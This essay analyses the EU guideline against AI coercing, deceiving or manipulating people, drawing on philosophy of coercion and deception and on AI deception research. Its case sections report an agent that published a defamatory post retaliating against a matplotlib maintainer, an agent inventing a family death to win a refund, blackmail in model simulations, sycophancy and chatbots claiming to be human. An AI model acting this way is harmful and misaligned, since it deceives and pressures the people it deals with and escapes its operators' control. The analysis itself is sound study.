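# Human autonomy and manipulation by AI systems

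## The rule against subordinating, coercing, deceiving or herding people

Human autonomy is a person's ability to govern their life by reasons and values they accept as their own. Employers, advertisers, governments and relatives have always been able to weaken it. In April 2019, a group of experts in Brussels proposed a rule to protect it from AI: "AI systems should not unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans."

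The rule comes from the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, written by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had appointed the group's 52 members from companies, universities and civil society in 2018. The group presented the Guidelines on 8 April 2019, after more than 500 comments on a first draft, according to the document's official page, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Guidelines are not binding. The Commission issued a communication the same day, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and welcomed the group's work, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator.

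Respect for human autonomy is the first of four principles in the text, followed by prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Immediately after the prohibition, the group called for systems that augment, complement and empower people's cognitive, social and cultural skills, and for a division of work between people and machines that leaves people a meaningful choice.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

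Four months earlier, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had a shorter rule, which defined autonomy as "freedom from subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems". The group said this entitled people to decide whether to be subject to an AI system's decisions, to know when they are dealing with such a system, to opt out and to withdraw. It derived the principle from human dignity, reasoning that people have worth simply by being human and so should be free to make choices about their own lives, and that informed consent puts this freedom into practice.

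In the draft, the group had already called for protection from deception and manipulation, but under the separate heading of individual freedom. In the final text, it moved both into the principle of autonomy and added conditioning and herding, two words that appear in neither draft passage. People usually notice an order or a threat, but someone whom a system deceives or conditions may feel entirely free. The group made much the same point in the final text's discussion of human agency, where it warned of influence that is hard to detect because it may work on subconscious processes.

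The group also added qualifiers, most conspicuously "unjustifiably". In the passage on individual freedom, it changed "coercion" to "illegitimate coercion" and "manipulation" to "unfair manipulation". It did not define any of the six verbs. The glossary covers terms such as bias and traceability, but it does not help a company determine whether its product "conditions" people.

### The word "unjustifiably"

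A flat ban would prohibit too much. In automatic emergency braking, for example, sensors detect an obstacle, software estimates that a collision is imminent, and the car brakes whether or not the driver has touched the pedal. The machine overrides the person, which looks like subordination under the draft's wording. Hardly anyone objects, because the intervention is brief and predictable, it protects pedestrians who never agreed to bear the risk of the driver's inattention, and the driver had no time to deliberate.

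A medicine reminder has a different justification. Suppose a woman with high blood pressure asks an app to prompt her every morning and show how many days in a row she has confirmed her dose. The app conditions her, because it uses small rewards to build a habit. But she chose the habit, knows how the app produces it, and can switch the app off.

Small changes can remove either justification. If her insurer raises the premium whenever the streak breaks, she consents under pressure. If the app exaggerates the danger of missing one tablet, it deceives her, which she did not agree to when she accepted reminders. A carmaker that triggered the brakes remotely over a late lease payment would be using the same mechanism with no justification.

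The Guidelines contain no test for separating such cases, but EU law has a relevant one. Article 52 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, one of the group's main sources for its principles, permits limits on a right only if they are provided for by law, are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, and leave the essence of the right intact. This test suits public authorities better than companies, because companies do not make laws. The group also did not think every limit could be justified. Smuha quotes a passage of the final text that treats some rights, including human dignity, as absolute, and another that says developers should not proceed with a system in a form that allows no ethically acceptable trade-off.

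The adverb "unjustifiably" also fits some of the verbs poorly. Coercion can plainly be justified, as when police enforce a court order. Whether manipulation can be justified depends on whether the word already implies that the influence is wrong. If it does, "unjustifiably manipulate" is redundant; if not, the rule allows manipulation that is justified. The group probably meant the second reading, since it wrote "unfair manipulation" elsewhere.

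### Three accounts of autonomy

What counts as a justification depends partly on what autonomy is, and philosophers have given quite different answers.

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant used "autonomy" to mean the will's capacity to give itself the moral law, which is narrower than running one's own life. His demand to treat people always as ends and never merely as means matters most here. In his example, a borrower promises to repay a loan, knowing he will not. The lender cannot agree to what is really happening, because the scheme works only while she is ignorant of it. This explains why deceiving people for their own good can still wrong them. Later Kantians extend the reasoning to threats, since a robbery victim knows what is happening but her refusal would make no difference. The demand fits software less well, because it concerns how one rational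 agent regards another, and a ranking algorithm has no attitude toward anyone. A Kantian must therefore direct the complaint at the people who built or deployed the system, or argue that the system is itself an agent with duties.

A second family of theories concerns whether people endorse their own motives. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with the same craving, one who takes the drug while wishing to be rid of the craving and one who is content to be moved by it. Only the first is at odds with the desire that drives him. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. On this view, a person can bind herself without losing autonomy. Dworkin's example is Odysseus,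 who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can sail past the Sirens. The woman with the medicine reminder does something similar on a smaller scale.

An influence applied for long enough may produce both a desire and the person's endorsement of it. Dworkin saw this and required that the reflection itself be free of manipulation and deception. That repairs the theory, but it now needs an account of manipulation before it can identify an autonomous person, so it cannot be used to explain what manipulation is.

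Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), set three conditions for an autonomous life: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from the will of others. He illustrated the need for options with two invented cases. A man trapped in a pit has enough food but can choose only things like whether to eat now or later. A woman on an island spends every waking moment escaping a predator. Both make choices all day, but neither leads an autonomous life. On Raz's analysis, coercion and manipulation both violate independence by subjecting one person's will to another's. Coercion reduces a person's options, while manipulation distorts how the person reaches decisions or forms preferences.

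Raz's account fits the Guidelines' list best because it covers the options available to a person as well as her thinking. A completely honest chatbot could still damage autonomy if a city made it the only way to apply for housing. The account doesn't settle whose will a person is subject to when she is influenced by software that nobody is directing at the time.

### What each of the six effects acts on

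The six effects act on a person at different points. A courier who gets all her work through one delivery app could, in principle, experience all six.

| Effect | Meaning | Acts on | In the courier's app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Getting someone to act by a threat or by removing every acceptable alternative | Options | If she refuses an order, the app suspends her account |
| Deception | Causing someone to hold a false belief, on most accounts intentionally | Beliefs | The screen shows forty waiting orders when there are six |
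| Manipulation | Influence that works by bypassing or corrupting a person's reasoning | Reasoning | The worst-paid shifts appear late at night, when she is too tired to compare them |
| Conditioning | Shaping habits over time by rewarding or punishing what a person does | Habits | Small bonuses arrive at unpredictable intervals until she checks the app without deciding to |
| Herding | Moving many people the same way, so that they stop acting on their own information or lose sight of alternatives | The behaviour of others | Each of a thousand couriers learns that the rest are heading for the station, and follows |
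| Subordination | Placing people under a power that decides for them and that they cannot effectively question or leave | Standing | Software decides who works, with no reasons and no appeal |

The rule does not cover rational persuasion, which is influence by facts and arguments that the person can examine and reject. If the app accurately shows the courier that pay is a fifth higher near the station tonight, and she goes there, her autonomy is intact.

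One feature can have several of these effects at once. A false order count shown to every courier, for example, both deceives and herds. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. Correcting the count ends the deception, but explaining the bonus scheme may not end the conditioning, since the courier can understand the scheme and still reach for her phone. Coercion can leave beliefs and reasoning intact, and a person who gives in to a credible threat may be reasoning very well. Subordination can persist even in a week when every decision goes the courier's way, because it depends on what she could do if one went against her. "Herding" has the least settled meaning of the six terms. Shoshana Zuboff, in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), used it for steering a person by arranging their surroundings so that other courses of action are closed off.

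### The software, and the three roles it can play

Much of the debate concerns language models and recommender systems. Developers train a language model to predict each next fragment of text from the fragments before it, then train it further on scores for its answers, which makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. A chatbot is a product built on such a model, and companies now also let models act as agents that browse, send messages and spend money. A recommender system chooses which items each user sees. It uses the past behaviour of that user and similar ones to estimate the chance that each candidate video or post will get a measured response, such as a click or a long view. It ranks the items by these estimates, records what the user does and adjusts the estimates. Neither procedure considers whether people would approve, on reflection, of its effect on them unless developers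 build that in, so a language model's flattering answer can score higher than an accurate one.

A person can use AI as a tool to deceive others. For example, a fraudster might have a language model write messages in the voice of the victim's daughter. The intention and the lie are the fraudster's, but the software lowers the cost and skill the fraud requires.

A product's design can also have this effect. A video app can keep a fifteen-year-old awake at two in the morning without anyone at the company wanting that. The engineers choose watch time as the target, and the system finds whatever increases it. The company is responsible, though an investigator may find nobody who intended the result. *Laying down the law on AI*, by the digital rights organisation Access Now, criticises the expert group that wrote the rule for failing to address the advertising business model, in which the features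 that make algorithms profitable also invite abuse.

An AI agent may also mislead someone without being instructed to. For example, a customer might ask an agent to obtain a refund, and the agent might falsely tell the airline that there has been a death in the family. The customer did not ask for the false claim, and no designer wrote it in. Whether the software "deceived" the airline in the full sense depends on whether deception requires an intention and whether software can have one.

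The grammatical subject of the Guidelines' sentence is "AI systems", which suits the refund case but leaves out the people in the other two. Loi, in *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, found a similar ambiguity in the draft and asked whether the AI or the people behind it were supposed to be trustworthy. Because the group had defined AI as something that acts in the world, Loi also asked whether the text even applied to a statistical model that only assists a human decision-maker. Smuha reports that the group responded with a paragraph that extends trustworthiness to all the people and processes around a system.

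### Early criticism

The harshest verdict came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and one of the group's 52 members. In an op-ed published within days, he called the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best text in the world on the subject (extracts are reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*). In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation*, he found "no real normative substance" in them. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final version, expressed similar disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

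Metzinger's complaint concerned the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, which the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, of the retailer Zalando, to draw up. Their list included AI systems that operate in disguise, so it would have ruled out one form of deception entirely. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, industry representatives pressed for the term's removal and got it. They count 26 of the 52 members as coming from companies or their lobbying associations, and four as experts in ethics. The final text instead lists covert AI as an example of a "critical concern". Smuha points out that every member signed, that none used the right to write a dissent, and that opinion on the most disputed points often did not divide by stakeholder group. However, her examples are artificial general intelligence and the principle of beneficence, so her observation does not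 settle who removed the red lines.

Other critics worried that the Guidelines lacked legal force. Klöver and Fanta noted that companies face no legal consequences for violating them. Access Now, which had a member in the group, called the text a useful starting point but feared that an emphasis on ethics would draw attention away from enforceable rights. Smuha replied that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, that expert groups have no power to make law, and that ethics and law complement each other. Many EU laws already applied to AI systems, and in June 2019 the same group published policy recommendations urging the EU to explore binding rules. These points are a good answer to the worry about legal force, and the EU did later legislate. Article 5 of its 2024 AI Act prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI. Smuha's reply does not answer the charge of vagueness, however,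 since a voluntary text can define its terms as well as a binding one.

Loi had raised a more awkward question about the draft, which proposed that people should be able to opt out of some kinds of AI scoring. Why should they have that right when AI scores them, but not when an insurer uses an ordinary actuarial table? The same question applies to all six verbs. If taking away the courier's work without reasons or appeal wrongs her, it wrongs her just as much when a human dispatcher does it.

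## Coercion: threats and the removal of acceptable choices

Most modern philosophy of coercion goes back to Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), and most of it uses the same example, a gunman who says "Your money or your life". Nozick started from an earlier definition by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and looked for cases it got wrong. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on the essay, ends up with seven conditions. A person P coerces another person Q into not doing an act A when:

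1. P threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A, and knows that he is threatening this.
2. The threatened consequence makes A a substantially less attractive option for Q.
3. Part of P's reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes A worse for Q.
4. Q refrains from A.
5. Q refrains at least partly in order to escape the consequence or make it less likely.
6. Q knows that P has made the threat.
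7. Q would be worse off doing A and suffering the consequence than not doing A.

In the gunman's case, A is keeping the wallet, and he meets all seven conditions. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* gives an example in which condition 5 fails. The victim thinks the gun is fake and hands over her money out of pity, so the gunman has not coerced her. Condition 7 deals with someone who says, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." You may well stop talking, but only because there is no longer any point.

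Condition 3 matters most for software, and it can be met even if P does not want Q to comply. A robber who has bet a friend that his victim will refuse hopes that she does. If she hands over her money, he has still coerced her, because he chose the penalty partly to make refusing worse. The same condition separates threats from warnings. An employer who tells his staff that the factory will close if they vote for a union is threatening them if he would rather keep it open and has committed himself to closing it to sway the vote. If he would want to close a unionised factory anyway and only wants them to know, he is warning them. The handout marks the case as disputed if his announcement is truthful but he makes it to deter them.

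### The baseline problem

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she accepts. Telling them apart requires a baseline for "worse" and "better". In Nozick's best-known case, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery. Nozick used whichever of these two baselines the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so the proposal is a threat.

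Harry Frankfurt thought the normal course of events was too unstable to serve as a baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a worse offer. According to a second handout from the same course, also titled *Coercion* (2026), Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", which compares the proposal with what would happen if the proposer contributed nothing.

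Alan Wertheimer made the moral baseline central in his 1987 book on coercion. On his theory, a coercive proposal must be wrongful, which usually means that it would leave the target worse off than she has a right to be. The target must also be morally entitled to give in. In Kiener's example, a threat to trample your flowers does not entitle you to kill someone, but a threat to cut off your arm may entitle you to damage a car. *Notes to Coercion* reports that Wertheimer let the choice of baseline depend on what was at issue.

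The moral baseline explains why "Sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive while "Do your job or I will fire you" is not. It also explains why coerced consent doesn't count, since the pressure that produced it was wrongful. Critics of the moral baseline point to the police officer who says "Drop the gun or I will shoot", which is a legitimate threat but still looks like coercion. They also complain of circularity, because if we must know that a proposal is wrong before we can call it coercive, we cannot explain the wrong by saying that it coerces. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, David Zimmerman raised this problem about wage labour. People who argue over whether capitalism coerces workers usually think they are arguing about freedom and that the answer will help them judge capitalism, but a moral baseline requires them to judge capitalism before they can answer.

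The phrase "illegitimate coercion" in the 2019 Guidelines implies, perhaps unintentionally, that some coercion is legitimate, which makes little sense if coercion is wrongful by definition. Identifying coercion before judging whether it is wrong is also more practical for AI, because people can agree that a system coerces its users before they agree on whether it should.

The choice of baseline matters when a company demands data. Suppose a storage service asks a new customer for access to her contacts in return for free space. She had no space before and can go elsewhere, so this is an offer on nearly any view. Suppose instead that the service tells a customer of ten years that it will lock her out of her photographs unless she agrees. Compared with what she expected, that is a threat. On Wertheimer's view, whether it is a threat depends on whether she has a right to get the photographs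 back. If the company lets her download them first, the company looks much more like Frankfurt's merchant.

Even with a new customer, coercion is harder to judge when she depends on the service. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) points out that people need some online services for essential transactions, and that the firms controlling these services can extract personal data by threatening to lock people out. Suppose a city accepts housing applications only through one private portal, and the portal requires an applicant's full location history. Joel Feinberg held that an offer can coerce if it leaves someone no choice but to accept or suffer something unacceptable, so he could call this coercive. Zimmerman would first ask whether the company itself had kept the applicant from a better alternative. Feinberg's view seems better for judging her consent, which is hardly free no matter who removed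 her other options. Zimmerman's question matters more when we decide how much to blame the company.

### Why coercion is not manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes coercion from manipulation using Allen Wood's definition of coercion as narrowing someone's acceptable choices to one. The coercer leaves the victim's decision-making intact and relies on her to pick the remaining option, so the result can be more certain than with manipulation. A gunman, for example, needs his victim to think clearly enough to compare losing her wallet with losing her life, or the threat may not work. Explaining how the influence works is a useful rough test, because it often weakens manipulation, whereas a clear explanation of the penalty tends to make a threat more effective.

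The same paper suggests that a search engine could exert coercive power over a dependent user by hiding results to serve its own objectives. This uses "coercive" too loosely, because a user who doesn't know that results are missing isn't giving in to anything. She is influenced through her mistaken picture of what is available. "Coercion" would fit better if she knew about the missing results and had nowhere else to look.

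One message can both coerce and deceive. A successful bluff coerces, even though the victim could have refused without suffering the penalty. Fear can also make people reason badly, and some people who make threats count on this.

### Whether software can coerce

The argument that software cannot coerce anyone relies on three conditions: a coercer must be a person or a group, must know that they are making a threat, and must choose the penalty partly because it makes refusal worse. According to the argument, software fails all three because it is not a person, knows nothing and has no reasons.

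Kiener reports that almost all theorists accept the first premise, but their aim is to exclude mere circumstances. A storm may leave a sailor no choice but to throw his cargo overboard, but it makes no demand and won't stop because he does so. Software can state a demand, check whether the person has met it and withhold the penalty if so. The reason for excluding storms therefore doesn't apply to software, though this doesn't show that software is a coercer in its own right.

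The second premise causes less trouble in practice, because there is often a person who knows that a threat is being made. *Beneficent Intelligence* gives the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until she pays. The criminal who released it may be asleep when the demand appears, but he knows what it is for. The question of whether the software itself can know that it is making a threat arises only when nobody planned or foresaw the threat.

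The main disagreement is over the third premise. Without some requirement of intention, too much counts as coercion. For example, a bank's software declines a card when the account is empty, which is a credible penalty for overspending, but the bank declines the payment because there is no money to cover it. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls accounts like Nozick's "coercee-focused" because they explain coercion by how the target's situation changes. Scott Anderson's rival account starts with the coercer, who uses a large difference in power to constrain what someone else can do. *Coercion as enforcement* defends this approach as more fundamental than one based on pressure. Anderson's account fits software that controls a lock or a payroll rather well, though it still seems to require that the power belong to someone.

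The case for defining coercion without reference to intention starts from the target's situation. A tenant who will lose her home unless she signs has the same reason to sign whether a landlord or an unsupervised program set the condition. The two cases are also the same on Feinberg's account, which is based on how harmful she considers the alternatives and how much pressure she feels. But a patient with a burst appendix also has only one acceptable option, and her consent to surgery is valid. A credible conditional penalty is therefore not enough to establish coercion.

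A better test is whether the penalty exists because it makes refusal less attractive. An engineer may have written it for that reason, or a system trained to reduce missed payments may have learned to threaten lockouts because lockouts worked, without anyone planning it. Both cases would pass the test, but the bank's declined card would not. Nozick required somebody to have that reason in mind. This test drops that requirement but keeps the distinction his third condition was meant to draw.

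Kiener describes an argument, due to Mitchell Berman, that there is no single concept of coercion, because what counts as coercion when we ask whether consent is valid may not count when we ask whom to blame. If software frightens a tenant into signing something, her signature might therefore be invalid even if nobody intended to frighten her. Software cannot compensate her, so any claim she has must be against the people who built or ran it.

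### Extortion with fabricated images and voices

When a person uses AI to extort money, all seven of Nozick's conditions can apply just as they do in extortion without AI. Suppose a man uses an image generator to make a sexual image of a teacher from her holiday photographs and threatens to send it to her school unless she pays. He makes the threat and chooses it for its effect, so he is the coercer, and the image generator is his tool, like a gun in a robbery.

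Blackmail is easier to judge morally when the material is fabricated. Blackmail over real secrets has long puzzled philosophers, because someone may be entitled to report a crime and yet do wrong by demanding something in return for silence. Nobody is entitled to circulate a fake sexual image of a teacher, so threatening to do so is wrong whatever the demand. If a caller uses a cloned voice to imitate a daughter crying and demands a ransom, however, he is bluffing, and the parent who pays has been both deceived and coerced.

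*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warned that existing systems could already use text and images for blackmail and threats. With such systems, an extortionist no longer needs to find out anything true about the victim. A blameless life, which used to offer some protection against blackmail, offers much less when the evidence can be invented.

### Automated penalties for workers and tenants

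A penalty can be coercive only if the person could avoid it by complying. If a delivery app cuts a courier's pay whatever she does, it harms her but doesn't coerce her. If she can avoid the cut only by accepting every order, the app may be coercing her. She also has to know about the condition. A courier who learns of a secret rule only when she loses her account was not giving in to it before then, though she may be from then on.

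Suppose a landlord's software adds a large fee each month unless the tenant gives it direct access to her bank account. She can't afford the fee or a move. The landlord set the fee to get that access, so condition 3 is satisfied even if he never looks at her file. A modest late fee that she accepted in the lease is harder to classify. Wertheimer would say it leaves her no worse off than she is entitled to be. On the non-moral accounts, it may still be coercive if the alternatives are bad enough, which leaves open whether it is justified.

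Automation doesn't create the coercion in these examples, since a rent collector with a notebook could impose the same terms. But it removes the chance that the collector would listen to an excuse. That loss belongs more to the wider problem of workers and tenants being subject to software they cannot question.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, and left a link under the closed request with the words "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." Shambaugh writes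 in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the agent had searched for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the agent's comment and notes that it later posted an apology.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with little supervision. The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh. The operator said they usually told the agent to reply to comments on its work without asking them first. After the backlash, the operator told the agent, "you should act more professional",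 but left it running for six days after the attack.

The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. It included "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!", along with an instruction not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

It is uncertain how much of this to believe. The Shamblog published activity records that show the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours in. The records are good evidence that software ran the account, but the operator could still have given it a short instruction along the way. In a later post, which the AI Incident Database reprints, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human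 wrote it while posing as an AI. These are one well-informed victim's estimates, and no one has published the private logs that could settle the question.

Willison called the attack an attempt to coerce someone into approving code, and Shambaugh says the agent tried to shame him into accepting it. These descriptions are partly right. The link under the closed request was plainly meant to pressure him, and Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a log the agent later posted, lists monitoring whether he "responds or doubles down" as a next step. But the agent made no threat before he rejected the code, and it did not offer to remove the post if he changed his mind. The log files the attack under "Counterattack". A language model's description of its own motives is weak evidence, but here it matches the order of events. On the public record, this was retaliation with some pressure to reconsider,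 and it does not meet Nozick's definition of coercion.

Shambaugh also did not give in. Most theorists hold that a threat coerces someone only if it succeeds, so even a clear threat would have been only attempted coercion. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh said the project had since decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth merging from anyone. He also estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, so the agent's post could do him some harm.

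In Anthropic's 2025 simulations, models resorted to blackmail. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports that more recent models threatened other AI agents when assigned the role of attacker, but this does not show how often newer models make threats unprompted.

Retaliation can also make later threats unnecessary. Another maintainer who hears about Shambaugh might feel pressured to accept an agent's code to avoid the same treatment, even though no one has threatened her. If an agent then wrote to her, "Merge this or I will publish a post about you", and she merged it for that reason, the case would meet nearly all of Nozick's conditions for coercion. It would still be unclear whether the agent knew it was making a threat and had chosen the penalty for its effect on her.

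## Deception: false beliefs caused by AI systems

Most philosophers define deception as intentional, so whether software can know or intend anything matters even more for deception than for coercion.

### Lying, misleading and deceiving

James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares competing definitions of both terms. Traditionally, a person lies when she tells someone something she believes to be false, intending him to believe it. The statement may turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner lied without deceiving them about where the man was.

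On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. Unlike lying, deception requires the attempt to succeed. The deceiver doesn't have to say anything false. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. In another, from Kant, a man packs a bag so that a thief will think he is going away. Silence can deceive too, as when you know that your company forced out its chief executive and let a colleague go on believing that he left for his health. Some philosophers would also count hiding a newspaper report from someone as deception, but Mahon answers that this leaves the person ignorant rather than mistaken.

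A hotel's booking chatbot could use all of these methods. It could say truthfully that two rooms are left at tonight's price, without mentioning that forty more are available for one euro extra. It could let a guest keep the mistaken belief that breakfast is included. It could also display a photograph of a receptionist and pause before replying, as if a person were typing.

Philosophers generally use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether intentionally or not. A minority, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, also use "deceive" for unintentional cases, so software can deceive people in their sense of the word.

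### Whether deception needs a mind

On the majority view, the hotel's chatbot seems unable to deceive anyone, because a deceiver must intend the guest's mistake and know the truth. The objection is that software has neither intentions nor beliefs, so the hotel may be deceiving the guest, but the chatbot is no more a deceiver than the photograph is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that an agent without beliefs cannot really mislead. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) holds that a deceiver must privately keep an accurate picture of the facts while giving out false information. Behaviour alone may not show whether a system has such a picture. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a language model can repeat a popular misconception simply because its training made those words likely.

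Some researchers define AI deception without referring to the system's mental states. Peter Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) likewise considers only whether a system's signals cause false beliefs that lead people to act in ways that benefit the system. Such definitions are useful for counting harms, since a pensioner who loses her savings because of a false belief is harmed regardless of what went on inside the software. But Park's definition ranges from strategic play in games to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* argues that this definition is too coarse to explain why a model produced a falsehood.

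In 2023, Francis Ward and colleagues kept intention and belief but defined both by behaviour. They used causal models, which are diagrams of what affects what, so that researchers can change one variable and work out what would follow. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate the definition. A system S deceives a target T about a claim when:

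1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action.
2. T believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. S does not believe the claim.

An agent S believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true and would act differently if it had observed it to be false. S intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. This is the case if the other policy would serve S at least as well were the outcome guaranteed.

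*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates deception with a small war game. A program S commands an army that is usually strong but occasionally weak. S has access to the army's strength, but its opponent T observes only whether the army defends or retreats. T's goal is to attack only a weak army. Suppose S earns two points if T does not attack, and one more for defending when strong or retreating when weak. If the army is weak and S honestly retreats, T attacks and S earns one point. If S defends instead, T does not attack, because most defending armies are strong, and S earns two points.

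When the army is weak and S defends, all three conditions hold. If T were certain never to attack, S would do better to retreat and earn three points, so it defends in order to stop an attack. T acts as though it had seen a strong army and would attack if it saw a weak one, so T falsely believes that the army is strong. S would defend whether the army was strong or weak, so by this definition S does not believe that the army is strong.

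The third condition does not require S to believe the opposite. Thomas Carson, whose work Ward's group drew on, defined human deception the same way. For example, if Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her.

The definition also gives investigators something to test in the case of the agent that invented a death in the family to get an airline refund. They can rerun the agent under changed conditions, which they cannot do with a human suspect. For example, they can check whether it still mentions a death when the refund is certain. They can also check whether it acts as if the death were real, by seeing whether it books a seat for the relative when it later plans the customer's family holiday. The results may be messy, because *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that models'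 beliefs are less stable and depend more on context than those of people or animals. A clear result would show that the falsehood served a goal, unlike a broken thermometer's false reading, but not that the agent deserves blame.

### Honest errors and invented facts

Language models sometimes invent facts, such as a court case with plausible parties and a date. A lawyer who relies on the case has a false belief, but Starace and colleagues do not count such inventions as deception, nor do they count bugs or outputs that the system itself treats as true. If the chatbot then bases its advice on the case, it has misled the lawyer without deceiving her. Its behavior is harder to excuse if training rewarded answers that sounded checked and it therefore claims to have checked the case in a database it never opened.

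Sycophancy is a less clear case of deception. Suppose a chatbot praises a student's faulty proof but finds the mistake when she says a rival wrote it. If the model praised the proof because training had rewarded it for pleasing users, there is a good case for calling this deception, but if her confidence led the model to misjudge the proof, the praise was an error.

A company still deceives its customers in the ordinary sense if it knows how often its chatbot invents cases and advertises the chatbot as reliable anyway.

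### Chatbots that claim to be human

In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips reports asking chatbots on five services in early November 2026 whether they were human. The one on Pi answered that it was an AI. On Nastia, one chatbot said it was not quite human, while another said it was "fully flesh and blood". A chatbot on Nomi said it definitely thought it was human, and one on Kindroid claimed to be a time traveller who was born human. On Character.ai, an imitation of Oscar Wilde insisted that it was human. Chatbots do sometimes claim to be human, then, but these few conversations do not show how often. The claims did not deceive Phillips, a legal scholar who had gone looking for chatbots, so they were at most attempts at deception.

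One can reasonably argue that the Wilde chatbot does not lie when it speaks as Oscar Wilde. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists fiction and role play among the ways of uttering a falsehood without lying, and people who choose to chat with Wilde, who died in 1900, do not expect a living man. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, held that you cannot lie to someone who has agreed to hear untruths.

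But that agreement has limits. An actor playing a doctor deceives nobody until a spectator collapses and he answers the call for help in character. Similarly, someone who asks the chatbot about Wilde's childhood is playing along, but someone who has talked to a companion every night for a month and suddenly asks whether anyone is there may not be. The software often can't distinguish these cases. Wrongly dropping the role briefly interrupts a game, while wrongly keeping it may leave a lonely person believing in someone who doesn't exist, so the software should drop the role whenever the question could be sincere. The "flesh and blood" answer is worse than Wilde's because nothing in it indicates that it is part of a story.

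An AI persona that users know is fictional can also deceive them about something else. For example, a user may know that her companion is software and still wrongly believe that no employee can read her messages.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Willison reports that a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025. Members of this Reddit forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes or seriously challenges their view. The Decoder reports that the team's accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

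The researchers compared a generic AI, an AI trained on the forum's style, and a personalised AI. The personalised AI was the most persuasive. For its comments, a second language model guessed each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments in which the accounts posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

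This was deception whether or not an AI system can intend to deceive. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment, so they knowingly presented false statements to people who had good reason to believe them. They led the forum's members to believe they were arguing with a person who had lived through the experiences described in the comments.

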